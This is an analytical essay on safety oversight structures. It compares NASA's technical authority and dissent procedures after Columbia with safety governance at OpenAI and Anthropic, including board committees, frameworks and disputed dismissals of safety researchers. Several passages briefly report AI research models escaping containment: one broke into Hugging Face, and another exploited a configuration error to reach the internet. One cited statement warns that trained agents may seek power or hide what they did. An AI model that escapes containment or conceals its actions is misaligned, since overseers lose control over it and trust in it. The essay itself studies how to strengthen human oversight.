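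But inspectors general depend on Congress to act on what they find. Congress can hold hearings, cut an agency's budget or refuse to confirm the president's nominees. After the January 2025 dismissals, Grassley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin wrote to the president to ask for the missing reasons. The president's party controlled both houses, and Congress did not use its stronger powers to get the inspectors general back. When the budget office withheld the council's money later that year, influential Republicans objected and got some of it released. The second dispute was smaller and easier for the White House to settle, so the two aren't a fair test of how much Congress cares. But they suggest that the same watchers can get quite different help from Congress in different disputes.

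A mirror team has no party behind it, so it would be in the inspector general's position, with the company's directors in place of Congress. Directors may be busy, and they may have chosen the chief executive whose managers the team criticises. The boards in the table suggest a partial remedy, because they have to vote before anyone can remove the watcher. If a developer's directors had to approve the dismissal of the team's leader, with the team's latest objections in front of them, the dismissal could not go through without their noticing.

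## Veto or advice: NASA's safety organisation after Columbia

Inspectors general can see almost anything in their agencies, but they can't order anyone to change course. That may be enough for an audit, which takes months. A mirror team would often have to object a few days before a launch, to a manager with a deadline, and advice may not achieve much at that point. After losing a second space shuttle in 2003, NASA created both posts for technical officials whose agreement managers need and an engineering centre that can only advise.

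The shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back from orbit on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

### Who paid the safety staff

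NASA's space centres employed safety specialists, and the Shuttle Program, the part of NASA that ran the shuttle, paid for their services. The Program's budget therefore determined how much checking it got, and the specialists depended on the Program for their livelihoods. The Program's manager had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, a single official represented the centre, the Program and NASA headquarters on safety at important reviews, so he had to assess his own work independently.

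NASA had received repeated warnings about this. After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff still relied on other programmes for money. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990. In March 2001, NASA's inspector general complained about the overlapping safety posts at Johnson. These critics had expertise and standing, but none could compel NASA to act, and the main weaknesses remained in 2003.

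Safety staff had some formal power before the accident. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate confirming that a shuttle was ready to fly, and NASA officials told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. But the Board found that safety staff were "largely silent" during *Columbia*'s flight. They had few means of doing their own analysis, so they could either accept the Program's engineering or argue with people who nearly always knew more. A mirror team with a veto but no computing time would be in much the same position.

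### The requests for a photograph

Engineers analysing the foam strike could not tell exactly where the foam had hit or how much damage it had done, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. On 21 January Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired their team, emailed his managers to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help. Two other requests reached managers by different routes.

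The next morning a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, asked the Defense Department to start planning. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's reconstruction from logs and emails. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no, but she did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. She also worried that turning the shuttle to face the cameras would interrupt its science experiments.

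Two safety officials heard about the request that day. One said he had been told the strike was within NASA's past experience. The other, Bryan O'Connor, the agency's most senior safety official, said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

A contractor's manager had told the engineers that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need", a term most of them could not define. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they wanted for assessing it. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but showed it to a colleague instead of sending it because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command. On 24 January Ham's team heard a short spoken summary of the engineers' analysis, but the official minutes left out the debris strike.

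Photographs might not have saved the crew, though the Board judged that a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early enough. A veto would have helped little, because *Columbia* was already in orbit and had to come down eventually. The engineers needed a right to information, and someone other than the mission's managers to decide the matter if a request was refused.

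### Approval from one body, a second opinion from another

The shuttle had 4,222 listed components whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. The Program had granted 3,233 of them a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. More than a third of these waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. The Program controlled the schedule, the budget and the waivers, so the managers who would suffer from a delay also decided which safety rules to set aside. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (Warwick, 2003).

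The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. One of the Board's models was Naval Reactors, which oversees the US Navy's nuclear propulsion and had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years. The programme also trains people relentlessly and encourages dissent, so it is hard to say how much of its safety record comes from formal authority.

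The Board's other figures support independent checking more clearly than a veto. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, examines US Air Force rockets and writes a letter verifying that each is ready. The rockets it checked had a 2.9% probability of failure, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Differences between the rockets may explain some of that gap.

According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), NASA first appointed technical "warrant holders" who were independent of the programmes. It later moved to something closer to Goddard's existing practice, in which engineering and safety each have a reporting line and funding separate from project management.

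A governance directive from NASA (2023) describes three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. A manager who wants to accept a risk to safety or mission success needs formal agreement from the relevant authorities. If the risk is to people's lives, those who will bear it must agree too. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, which explains the agency's rules from 2007, a programme must follow a technical authority's direction on requirements that the authority has set, but a manager who disagrees can appeal to a higher level. So a technical authority can veto a manager's decision, but the administrator, who heads NASA, can overrule both.

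The NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) has no such power. SpaceNews reported in 2003 that the center would draw on about 250 people from across the agency. It opened that November under Ralph Roe, who had managed the shuttle's vehicle engineering office, according to Spaceflight Now. A log from *Columbia*'s flight lists Roe among the managers who saw no need for the Air Force to look at the wing. Roe knew the shuttle well, but some engineers who had wanted photographs of the wing may have been wary of bringing him further concerns.

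Klamper, who interviewed Roe for Space News, put the centre's independent budget at about $50 million a year. That pays for its own tests and analysis, which safety staff lacked in 2003. The centre's job is to make sure the people deciding know the risks. "It's not that the NESC has the final say," one of its engineers said in a NASA history of the centre.

| | Technical authority | Engineering and Safety Center |
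|---|---|---|
| Funding | Separate from the programmes | From headquarters, through the chief engineer's office |
| Main work | Sets requirements, rules on waivers, agrees to risks or refuses | Tests, analysis and second opinions |
| If the manager disagrees | The manager must comply or appeal | The manager can go ahead, but the centre can take its view to the administrator |
| Who answers for safety | The programme manager | The programme manager |

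### How a dissent moves up

Any NASA employee can file a formal dissent, which the agency called a "dissenting opinion" until 2020. An engineer could file one, for example, if they think a project manager is wrong to fly with a particular valve.

1. The engineer tells the project's technical authority, who tries to settle the matter within the project.
2. If that fails, the engineer and the manager jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations.
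3. They present these together to the next level up in both the technical and the management hierarchies.
4. An engineer who is still dissatisfied can appeal again, as far as the administrator.

A senior official who rejects a dissent has to explain why to the engineer who raised it and to more senior officials. The director of a space centre can ask for a faster hearing. NASA forbids retaliation against dissenters.

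This would have given Rocha a recognised way past his managers. But the directive requires a dissent to have a "clear and sound rationale", and under Goddard's version it should rest on data. Rocha's team would have had trouble meeting that standard, because the data they needed were the photographs NASA had refused to get. An AI developer would need to let a mirror team dissent on the ground that a manager had withheld information, without having to show that the information was alarming.

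People may also be reluctant to use the procedure. Hyde and colleagues described several ways technical disputes drag on at NASA. Most commonly, a programme has accepted a risk and people keep objecting, but nobody files a formal dissent to force a resolution. Sometimes the threat of a dissent is enough to hold up a decision, so the procedure gives staff some power to delay even though the directive's steps include no automatic pause.

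Evidence from other agencies is discouraging. The Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog group, found few public success stories when it reviewed federal dissent channels in *Stifling Dissent*. Successes may be under-reported, though, since a manager who quietly fixes a problem has no reason to publicise the complaint.

### How the arrangements have held up

In 2018, NASA considered narrowing the scope of its technical authorities but left it unchanged after staff commented on the proposal, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). The *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) records that NASA's managers then decided to define the minimum that needed independent funding and to publicise the route for dissent. Some staff still seemed unsure how to object, fifteen years after *Columbia*. The 2023 directive that the technical authorities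 now work under also promotes "decision velocity", which encourages managers to decide faster.

The best recent test is Starliner, a Boeing capsule that first carried astronauts in June 2024. Several thrusters failed on the way to the International Space Station. In August NASA decided to bring the capsule home empty, although Boeing had confidence in it, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. In February 2026, about 20 months after the flight began, NASA classified it as its most serious type of mishap (NASA, 2026). Aerospace America reported that NASA's investigators found the agency had at times let its wish for two companies able to carry crews override concerns about Starliner's technical problems. NASA's administrator told staff that "the path we took did not reflect NASA at its best" (Isaacman, 2026, *Message from Jared Isaacman*).

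The technical authorities had to accept any safety risks before the flight, so presumably they accepted this one or someone senior overruled them. Either way, the veto did not keep the crew off a capsule with serious faults. The later decision to bring the capsule back empty is more encouraging, but NASA made it in public view and with no launch date at stake.

Later that February, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, published its annual report for 2025. According to NASA, the report listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with workforce, budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that budget cuts were reducing the staff to its smallest size since 1960, and that the move to buying flights as a commercial service had blurred who was accountable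 for safety. When experienced engineers leave, a technical authority keeps its formal powers but has fewer people who can tell when to use them.

Daleo (2025) reported that in July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the interim administrator, Sean Duffy, a letter of "formal dissent" against the White House's changes to the agency. They used the name of NASA's internal dissent procedure, but that procedure ends with the administrator and could not have reversed a decision made by the president's staff.

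### The argument for a veto

In 2002, the year before the accident, a task force advising NASA proposed that an independent safety body hold one of "three keys" to a launch, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt preparations for a flight. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a power at least as strong for AI, which would let a board of experts reject the training of a new model.

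The case for a veto rests largely on schedule pressure. A manager who follows a warning faces an immediate delay, while one who ignores it usually faces no consequences. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and each safe landing made the next strike look more like a maintenance problem. Managers find advice easier to dismiss each time nothing goes wrong, but a veto still binds them.

A veto may also shift the burden of proof to managers. The Board complained that NASA made engineers prove the shuttle was unsafe instead of making managers prove it was safe. If the safety team has to agree before a launch, the manager must bring the team evidence that the launch is safe.

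### The arguments against

The political scientist Scott Sagan, writing about nuclear security in 2004, warned that people may take less care when they know somebody else is also checking, which he called social shirking. A veto could make this worse, since a manager who has the safety team's approval can blame the team if something goes wrong. NASA evidently worries about this, because it states in its rules that technical authorities do not diminish the manager's responsibility, and it makes the same point about the Engineering and Safety Center. But a rule can't do much to change how responsible a manager feels.

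A second danger is that people save a veto for the worst cases and say too little about the rest. A team that thinks there is a 30% chance a model has a dangerous fault can easily say so in writing. Blocking the launch on the same evidence would start a dispute, and a team that loses a few of these disputes may lose its veto. The unfiled dissents at Goddard suggest that people avoid a formal step when it seems too drastic, though a dissent is much milder than a veto.

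People with the power to stop a launch also come under pressure to approve it. On the night before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. A senior NASA official said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it, which in practice gave the company a veto. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, overruled their engineers and signed a recommendation to launch. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had full legal power to shut the Davis-Besse reactor and still let it run. A chief executive who can't overrule a mirror team has a strong reason to choose an agreeable person to lead it.

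*How to design an AI ethics board* discusses five main design choices, including whether the board's decisions should bind the company. At OpenAI the internal safety group only advises, but a committee of directors can hold back a release.

### Making it costly to overrule an objection

An organisation can instead leave the decision with managers but make an objection harder to ignore by requiring a delay, a written order or a decision by somebody more senior.

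A hypothetical example shows how the power to delay a launch differs from advice or a veto. Suppose a developer launches 200 models and updates, of which 10 have a serious flaw. Its mirror team objects to 8 of those 10, and also to 19 of the 190 sound ones. If the team can only advise, managers will notice that 19 of its 27 objections, or about 70%, were mistaken, and may start to ignore them all. If it has a veto, it stops 8 flawed launches and 19 sound ones. If each objection causes a one-week pause for more tests, the company loses 27 weeks spread over 200 launches and gets a second chance to find 8 serious flaws, but only if the team can run the tests.

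Britain's House of Lords has a somewhat similar power, since it can delay most bills from the Commons for about a year but can't block them for good. Only seven Acts became law over its objections between 1911 and 2004, partly because governments would often rather compromise than wait. A one-week pause would create much less pressure to compromise.

The British civil service also uses written orders. The most senior official in each department answers to Parliament for its spending. If that official thinks a plan is poor value for money, they can ask the minister for a written direction, and must carry out the plan if the minister gives one. The letters go to the state auditor and normally become public. In April 2022 Matthew Rycroft, the top official at the Home Office, wrote that there wasn't enough evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would be value for money. The home secretary,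 Priti Patel, directed him to proceed. The next government cancelled the scheme in 2024 and put its cost at £700 million. The procedure didn't stop a policy that ministers badly wanted, but it made clear who had chosen it. For a mirror team, a written direction deals with the worry about responsibility better than a veto does, because the manager has to sign for the risk personally.

NASA's dissent procedure is the model for sending a decision upwards. It suits a company because it needs no outside body, and a senior official may see a risk that a manager with a deadline has stopped noticing. But it helps only if the dispute reaches somebody under less pressure than the manager. NASA's leaders wanted a second company to carry crews, so an engineer worried about Starliner might have met the same pressure at every level. An AI developer's chief executive often sets the launch date, in which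 case a mirror team's objection would have to go past the chief executive to the directors.

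## Safety oversight inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Directors need the authority and the time to deal with objections that have to go past the chief executive. OpenAI has a board committee that can hold back a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives more of the work to a designated officer and lets an outside trust choose some of its directors. At both companies, the people most likely to find a problem are ordinary employees, who can advise against a launch but can't stop one.

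### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closest to the work. Its members are leaders from different parts of the company, so some of them may help review plans from their own departments. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group approves the company's threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to severe harm, but its advice on safeguards isn't binding.

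OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

This power probably became harder to withdraw in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, says the committee effectively has a right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a release. The company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission when they make such decisions, not shareholders' financial interests.

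| Body at OpenAI | What it can advise or ask | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Nothing, if the company's leaders disagree |
| Company leadership | Receives the group's recommendations | Any training run or release |
| Safety and Security Committee | Asks for information and more data | A release, until its concerns are resolved |

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had asked for more information before its final review "many other times", which also delayed the models, and that nobody had pushed back. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models were late or what changed during the delays.

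If Kolter is right, the committee's questions delayed more launches than its formal requests did. This is encouraging for a mirror team, which would rely on questions, though managers knew that this committee could delay the model's release until they answered. A mirror team would need the directors' backing to get the same response.

The committee's main weakness is its limited capacity. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. The committee may have staff whom OpenAI hasn't announced, but without them it would depend on the managers it oversees for most of its facts. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has not disclosed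 whether anyone told the committee beforehand about earlier failures to contain its models.

The coalition also complained that nearly all the nonprofit's directors sat on the company's board. Kolter was the only one who didn't at the time. Two newer directors run companies that are substantial OpenAI customers. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board.

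### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a more regular set of checks. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before the public can use it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they didn't yet meet its safety standards. The company accepts that asking for stronger evidence slows its releases.

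If a research model reaches the internet, OpenAI's monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Another system, Control Room, can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output also stops if Control Room fails. An automatic pause doesn't require anyone to persuade a manager first, as the engineers who wanted photographs of *Columbia*'s wing had to do. But the monitors detect only what their designers have anticipated, and people still decide when work resumes. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

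Safety cases would go further, because the people who want to continue training would have to argue that it's safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to shift the burden of proof in this way. OpenAI's early guidelines, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The framework for full safety cases, which OpenAI was still writing in September, will need to specify who can reject one. If only the head of training can, safety cases will add little independent scrutiny.

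OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain reports that the company classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity without first updating the framework to specify those safeguards. OpenAI had slowed some training and promised an update on 18 August, but it restarted its largest training run ten days later.

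OpenAI adopted protections for Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. The coalition objects that the company improvised these protections when it should have set the standard in advance. Whether the restart broke the framework depends on how the rule is interpreted, and OpenAI's own leaders interpreted it. A mirror team could have presented a different interpretation to the directors before training resumed.

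The company's two frameworks also have different legal force. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking its newer Frontier Governance Framework, but not for breaking the Preparedness Framework alone. The coalition considers the enforceable framework weaker, partly because it applies mainly to models released outside the company and under it OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts. OpenAI presents the Frontier Governance Framework as a legal baseline and says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework where its own practices go further. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee, and the company must publish its reasons for them within 30 days.

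### Why Paul Christiano joined the committee

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led work on language models at OpenAI, joined the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. If he stays off the company's board, OpenAI will have the second nonprofit-only director it had promised.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but stressed that these were subjective estimates and not the output of a model.

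The first part of his argument is that AI may soon automate AI research, possibly within several months but possibly not for several years. AI systems that do research would then build better versions of themselves. He thinks algorithms could improve more in the six months after full automation than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.

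The second part concerns how developers train AI agents, since reinforcement learning may lead an agent to pursue more reward by seeking power or hiding what it has done. Christiano thinks recent incidents have shown that this danger is more than theoretical. Rapid progress would make alignment harder to achieve and failure much more harmful.

Christiano doesn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He expects this to require coordination between governments, but a developer can still strengthen its safeguards, slow down when necessary and share evidence about the risks. He joined OpenAI because he believed it could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he hoped to contribute expertise. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should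 judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

The appointment gives the committee a member who can question technical evidence without relying on a manager's summary. It also resembles the case of the British coalition MPs who asked more questions because they disagreed with a policy. But Christiano is one part-time director, and the evidence he needs will still come mostly from employees. He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously his new colleagues took the risks, but this was a first impression, formed before he had experienced a disputed release.

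### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, and added that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public.

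OpenAI rejects this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its article.

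Both accounts say that senior people are responsible for separate subjects, but they differ on whether these people still form a team. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the answer depends on whether the people share staff, meetings and a budget. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May, lists a Head of Preparedness separately from the Head of Safety Systems, so on paper preparedness work had its own leader at the time.

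Dividing the work by subject has advantages. Judging whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires different knowledge from testing its hacking ability. Specialists who work alongside others in their field are likely to hear about new methods sooner. Each danger also has a named owner, so a director worried about biological risk knows whom to call.

The main drawback of dividing assessments by subject is that some dangers involve more than one. The Preparedness Framework gives the example of a model that is very good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction. Such a model might get past the systems that restrict and monitor it, and OpenAI could then lose track of all the other risks. The head of cybersecurity might rate the first ability correctly and the head of self-improvement the second, and both might miss the combination. Under OpenAI's account,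 Jain would presumably have to put the two assessments together, but a head of safety has many other duties, and a separate team could do this as its main job.

Separate subject leads may also find it harder to object than a team responsible for the whole assessment, which can refuse to say that a model is ready. Three specialists may each report that their own part looks acceptable without any of them having to defend the overall conclusion.

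Both arrangements differ from mirror teams because a subject lead follows one danger through the whole company, while a mirror team follows one manager. The lead for biological risk would probably notice that a model gives dangerous laboratory advice. A mirror team for product release would be better able to notice that the release manager had cut testing from two weeks to three days, which affects every subject. An AI developer could use both, with subject leads supplying the expertise and mirror teams checking that managers gave the leads enough time and access.

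### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable to human monitors. Wang had helped lead the safety case programme.

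The reasons for the dismissals are contested. OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) in *Fortune*. The company also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations of its information-handling policies. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

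OpenAI issued a second statement on 9 October, after the researchers replied in public. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company added that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not publish details of what each person had done.

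The researchers gave their account on 8 October in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted in good faith and within the company's working norms at the time, though their cases differed.

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally, that it was dismissing him over the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for an investigation without precedent, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.
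- Wang said the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, according to the letter, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. The department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni said he had coordinated his work with other companies with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

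The three also denied giving *The Information*, a technology news site, the material for an article about new models that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own efforts to limit such models. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside safety group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why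 OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal.

Disappearing messages are poor evidence for or against a leak. Somebody could have used them to hide one, but many people who work on security use them as a routine precaution, and the messages that might have settled the question no longer exist.

OpenAI may have good reasons to keep its findings private. A public account could expose the company to a lawsuit, reveal the information it was trying to protect or harm the people involved. A developer also can't let each employee decide which secrets to share, especially when outsiders could use them to attack its systems. But without the findings, nobody outside the company can check whether the policies were as clear as OpenAI says or whether it enforced them equally against other staff. The researchers' account is more detailed, but they have an obvious interest in defending their conduct, and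 OpenAI has not confirmed the specific reasons they say it gave them.

The researchers also worried about the effect on the people who remained. If OpenAI could dismiss people for conduct that was normal a month earlier, they wrote, everyone there would have to guess what was allowed. This worry applies regardless of who was right about the violations, because an employee who sees colleagues removed without a clear explanation may stop talking to outside experts even when the rules allow it.

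The letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named METR among four organisations.

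Neither of OpenAI's published frameworks gives the Safety and Security Committee a role in dismissing safety staff. Such a role could have helped both sides. The directors could have read the confidential findings, heard the researchers' replies and decided whether to approve the dismissals. If the directors had approved, OpenAI could have told its staff, without publishing the evidence, that somebody other than the researchers' managers had examined it.

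### Two warnings about monitoring

The House Democrats' letter also describes a case in which internal criticism seems to have had little effect. It cites a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

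The employees had the information and told people who could act on it, but they apparently had no right to a reasoned answer and no way to take the matter to someone who didn't have a launch date to meet. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Congress had not mentioned the employees' warnings. The company would have found the warnings harder to overlook if they had gone on a record that the Safety and Security Committee read every month.

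These warnings deserved more than a reply about the schedule, because improving the monitoring would have cost much less than cancelling a launch. Still, the right warning is easy to pick out after an accident. OpenAI's executives may have received many others that proved mistaken, and they couldn't have stopped testing for all of them.

### Anthropic's officer, reviewers and trust

Since 2023, Anthropic has set out how it handles severe risks mainly in its Responsible Scaling Policy. When METR compared companies' safety policies in December 2025, it used version 2.2 and listed Anthropic among eight companies that set conditions for halting a model's development. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0, which dropped the policy's central commitment to stop training more capable models whenever the company's safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would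 do little good if less careful competitors carried on.

The newer policy separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months that explains what its models can do, how they might cause harm and how well the safeguards work. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic gave up a rule that could have stopped the company and promised more information in exchange, which moved its policy away from a veto and toward scrutiny rights. Anthropic revises the policy often, so these details may change.

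The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Under version 2.2, this officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, so the officer could stop a release as well as advise on it. The officer also received reports of possible violations and had to tell the board about serious ones.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder has the standing to disagree with the chief executive, and someone who understands the research is hard to mislead. But Kaplan also had a senior role in the research that the policy was meant to restrain. The officer looks more like a minister for safety than a shadow minister, since the person who scrutinises the work also helps to run the company.

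Internal reviewers come closer to a shadow cabinet's role. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to ask teams that knew the relevant work to comment on its safety reports. If the chief executive and the officer then decided to release the model, they first had to send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff critics therefore had some assurance that the directors could read their criticism in time to act on it, although the reviewers could not stop a release themselves.

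In October 2025, Anthropic published some of this criticism alongside a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage human work. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. The published reviews came from its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, and from METR. The internal reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion but questioned parts of the reasoning.

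This is a useful precedent, because publication makes it harder for a company to tell outsiders that its own staff were unanimous. But it was an easy test, since Anthropic had already released the models and the reviewers agreed with the main finding. If reviewers called an imminent launch unsafe, the company's response would show much more clearly whether it will publish criticism it dislikes. Kolter's testimony about delays at OpenAI is better evidence that scrutiny changed a decision, but the critics there were directors.

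Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees safety less directly. Its trustees own no shares in the company and can elect some of its directors, a number designed to grow to a majority of the board. They can't halt a launch themselves. If they think the board is neglecting safety, they can choose different directors, but that takes time and is of little use a few days before a release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the investors whose influence the trust is supposed to balance could weaken it.

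Anthropic has also changed its rules at a convenient moment. It adopted version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, about a week before it first applied a stricter set of safeguards to a new model. The revision narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against some employees with access to the systems that hold the model weights. The original standard may have been unrealistic, since such insiders are very hard to defend against. But the people who would have had to meet it helped propose the change. Anthropic's board had to approve the change after consulting the trust, which is some protection, though less than a vote by people outside the company.

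### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers both companies. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk.

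The Act protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list journalists or outside safety groups. METR had an official role in OpenAI's investigation, but the Act gave Korbak no clear protection for talking to it. If the Act had covered disclosures to independent evaluators hired by the developer, Korbak would have had a stronger claim to protection, although OpenAI could still have argued that it dismissed him for something else.

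The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, with roughly the same threshold of deaths or damage as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. An engineer who says that a model is becoming harder to monitor may be describing an early stage of that danger, but a court might decide that it was not yet specific or substantial enough. Other California laws protect employees who report legal violations more generally, but a reckless safety practice is not necessarily illegal.

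Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses of wrongdoing. The monthly update is close to a mirror team's right to a timely answer, though a month is far too long to wait when a launch is days away.

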